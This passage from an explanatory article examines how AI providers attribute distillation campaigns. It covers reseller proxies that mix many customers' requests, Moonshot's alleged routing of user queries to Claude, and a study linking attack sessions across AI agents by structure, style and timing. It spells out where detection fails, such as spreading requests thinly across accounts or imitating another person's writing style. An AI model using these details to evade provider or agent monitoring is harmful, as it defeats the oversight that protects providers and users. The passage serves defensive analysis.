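The strongest outside support comes from the US government. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models. All of these companies except StepFun also appear in Anthropic's disclosures. Anthropic also accuses Xiaomi and SenseTime, which the agencies don't name.

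It is unclear how independent this support is, because Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities and the agencies may have relied partly on them. Anthropic's two disclosures also contain no logs or account records that an outsider could use to check the attribution.

Moonshot declined to comment on the September report, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi didn't respond to a request for comment made outside business hours, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. Alibaba didn't immediately respond, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic blocks Russian hackers, Chinese AI labs accused of misusing Claude*.

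Chinese officials have rejected the wider accusations, which the Commerce Ministry said had "no factual or legal basis." *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026) quotes an embassy spokesperson who called the agencies' claims a deliberate attack on China's progress in AI. After Anthropic's June letter, Chen and Zhang (2026) published a response from Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. He said distillation was a common technique and accused Anthropic of trying to hold back Chinese competitors. Distillation is common, but that doesn't settle whether the companies ran the accounts.

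### When the text comes from ordinary customers

In September, Anthropic claimed that Moonshot had secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude, so customers who thought they were using Moonshot's own model, Kimi, received Claude's answers. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests in ten days from 5,380 accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. It says Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges and used them for training.

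Such traffic would be very hard to find by its text. The requests were real questions from unrelated people, so they shared no project that an intent encoder could detect and didn't need a repeated prompt. Each account sent only about 56 requests. Even if the detector in the example above still flagged 1% of them, only about 2% of the accounts would reach three flags.

Anthropic says DeepSeek did something similar with customers who used certain programming tools, and it attributes 12.1 million exchanges over 14 days in July to DeepSeek. Xiaomi allegedly saved its users' sessions and replayed them to Claude later, without using Claude's answers to serve those users. The users had written ordinary requests, but the timing of the copies depended on Xiaomi's software.

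This traffic may still contain exact links. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly carried references that Claude had issued in one session into another. A provider that recorded which account received each reference could connect the two sessions without comparing their meaning. Anthropic doesn't say whether it did this.

Linking also exposes people who never chose to use Claude. One forwarded request, from an engineer building a system for a large Chinese state-owned company, contained internal code and working login credentials. If a provider indexed such requests, a reviewer who opened the resulting cluster would mostly be reading the private work of Moonshot's customers. These customers did not know they were part of a campaign, and nothing they wrote would reveal it.

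### Many people behind one account

Resellers create the same confusion on a smaller scale. They collect accounts, often by abusing free credits or using stolen payment cards, and sell access through a proxy that forwards each customer's requests. Matt Lenhard found that many of these services use open-source software to spread requests across a pool of API credentials (cited in Willison, 2026).

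Researchers at Okta, a company that sells login systems, examined a reseller called Poison Claude. It charged 5% to 15% of the official price and told customers it would send each request through an account they couldn't see. A configuration mistake revealed 881 users, 872 of them active. A second service had nearly 970 users, according to The Hacker News.

Okta doesn't report how many accounts Poison Claude held, but suppose it had 100, chose one at random for each request, and received 20 requests a day from each of its 881 users. An average account would then send 176 requests a day for about 160 different people. If the robot builder were a customer, the three questions would be sent from three different accounts about 97% of the time. The builder would get the benefit of separate accounts without opening any or meaning to hide.

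Keeping a separate request history for each account would be useless here, because each history would mix small pieces of many people's work. Linking the 100 accounts by payment or network would help much more, because it would put all three robot questions in one group of 17,620 requests. In the earlier example, about 15,000 of a day's 3 billion requests were closer to the battery question than the torque question was. A group of 17,620 would contain fewer than one such request on average. A provider could use account evidence to find the account network, then search by text within it.

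The search still wouldn't establish which of the 881 customers had asked each question. In another of its September cases, Anthropic investigated an account used to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. It found that the account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer had written the application in about an hour, and judging the whole account by that hour would have cast suspicion on all the others.

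The February disclosure describes a proxy network with more than 20,000 accounts that mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. Anthropic sees the mixing as a way to avoid detection. ChinaTalk, a newsletter that investigated the market, considers this a misreading and says the proxies mainly serve the much larger number of Chinese developers who want cheap access. In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Uren (2026) also lists professors, students and hobbyists among the customers. He reports that resellers split one subscription among several people and sell logs of these users' conversations to model developers.

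ChinaTalk's explanation fits the low prices and public advertising better than the idea that AI companies built the market for themselves. It doesn't rule out distillation, since a company can buy the logs or rent the same proxies. SenseTime allegedly bought transcripts from outside vendors rather than sending the original requests to Claude itself. In such a case, linking accounts could reveal the reseller but not the buyer.

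A provider that only wants to stop resale can ban the whole network without separating the customers, because all of them are using accounts that break its rules. However, some proxies use API keys stolen from legitimate companies, so a ban could cut off the victim. The operators may also return. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind another platform in May 2026, the platform's operator regained access within days.

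### Linking sessions by structure, timing and style

Anthropic's evidence is private, but *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (Park, Choi and colleagues, July 2026) tests similar signals on synthetic data. In its scenario, an organization runs several AI agents behind one gateway. An attacker sends malicious instructions to different agents at different times, and the gateway has to link the sessions without knowing who sent the instructions.

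The dataset has 2,000 sessions. Of these, 70% are harmless, 15% are isolated attacks, and 15% belong to 24 campaigns with about 12 sessions each. The system compares two sessions in three ways:

- **Structure:** which tools the agent called, in what order, and what it did after an error.
- **Timing:** the gaps between tool calls, the length of the session, and the size of the data passed.
- **Style:** short sequences of characters in the prompt, which capture punctuation, word endings and habitual phrasing.

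The method computes separate cosine similarities for structure, style and timing, then adds them with fixed weights. The weights that worked best in calibration were 0.6 for structure, 0.4 for style and zero for timing.

The table below gives the AUC for telling whether two sessions come from the same campaign. The last column comes from a separate set of 120 sessions, in which the researchers made each attacker write in two styles and gave several attackers the same style. It compares pairs of sessions by one attacker in different styles with pairs by different attackers in the same style.

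| Evidence used | AUC, main dataset | AUC when style was misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Style | 0.71 | 0.27 |
| Timing | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Weighted combination | 0.82 | 0.60 |

In the harder test, writing style did worse than guessing because it favored the wrong pairs. Including it also made the combination perform worse than structure alone. A provider that relied on writing style could easily link colleagues who use the same template and miss one person who writes in two ways.

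Scoring each session's danger separately and then linking sessions with similar scores worked little better than chance, with an AUC of at most 0.52. Language models that read the sessions in batches of 50 did no better, partly because each batch contained only part of a campaign.

The poor result for timing doesn't contradict Anthropic's use of it, because Park and colleagues measured the rhythm within single sessions, while Anthropic saw synchronized traffic across groups of accounts. A shared schedule can be visible across thousands of requests but not in a dozen separate sessions.

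An AUC of 0.82 is also much less useful than it sounds. Two thousand sessions form 1,999,000 pairs, of which only 1,728 belong to the same campaign. When the researchers ranked all the pairs, only two of the top 20 were correct, though that is more than 100 times better than picking pairs at random. The top 100 contained five of the 1,728 true pairs.

Park and colleagues recommend filtering out most harmless traffic first and using the scores to choose cases for human review, never to block automatically. The disguises they tested lowered accuracy only slightly, but they did not test an attacker who could see the system's scores. The data were synthetic, and the AUC was only 0.66 to 0.71 in small trials on two real agent frameworks.

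### Evidence held by several providers

OpenAI and Google have made similar accusations. OpenAI said in January 2025 that DeepSeek may have used its data to train a rival model, and Google published a report on distillation attempts in 2026. The agencies' advisory lists versions of GPT, Gemini and Grok as targets along with Claude.

A company can spread one campaign across several providers. Anthropic says Zhipu collected answers to cybersecurity challenges from another American company's model and used Claude mainly to grade them. Anthropic would have seen grading tasks, while the other company would have seen the attempts to solve the challenges.

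Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to share information about distillation attempts, according to Music Business Worldwide, which cites Bloomberg. Anthropic believes antitrust rules make such sharing harder and has asked Congress to help. ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that the agencies also want cloud platforms and API resellers to take part, since a request may pass through both before it reaches the model.

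Account evidence would probably be easier for providers to share than embeddings. They can compare IP addresses or payment details directly, whereas sharing embeddings would require a common encoder and could expose users' text. Account evidence works best for networks that already look suspicious. If the robot builder asked one provider about batteries and another about torque, neither would have a reason to share anything.
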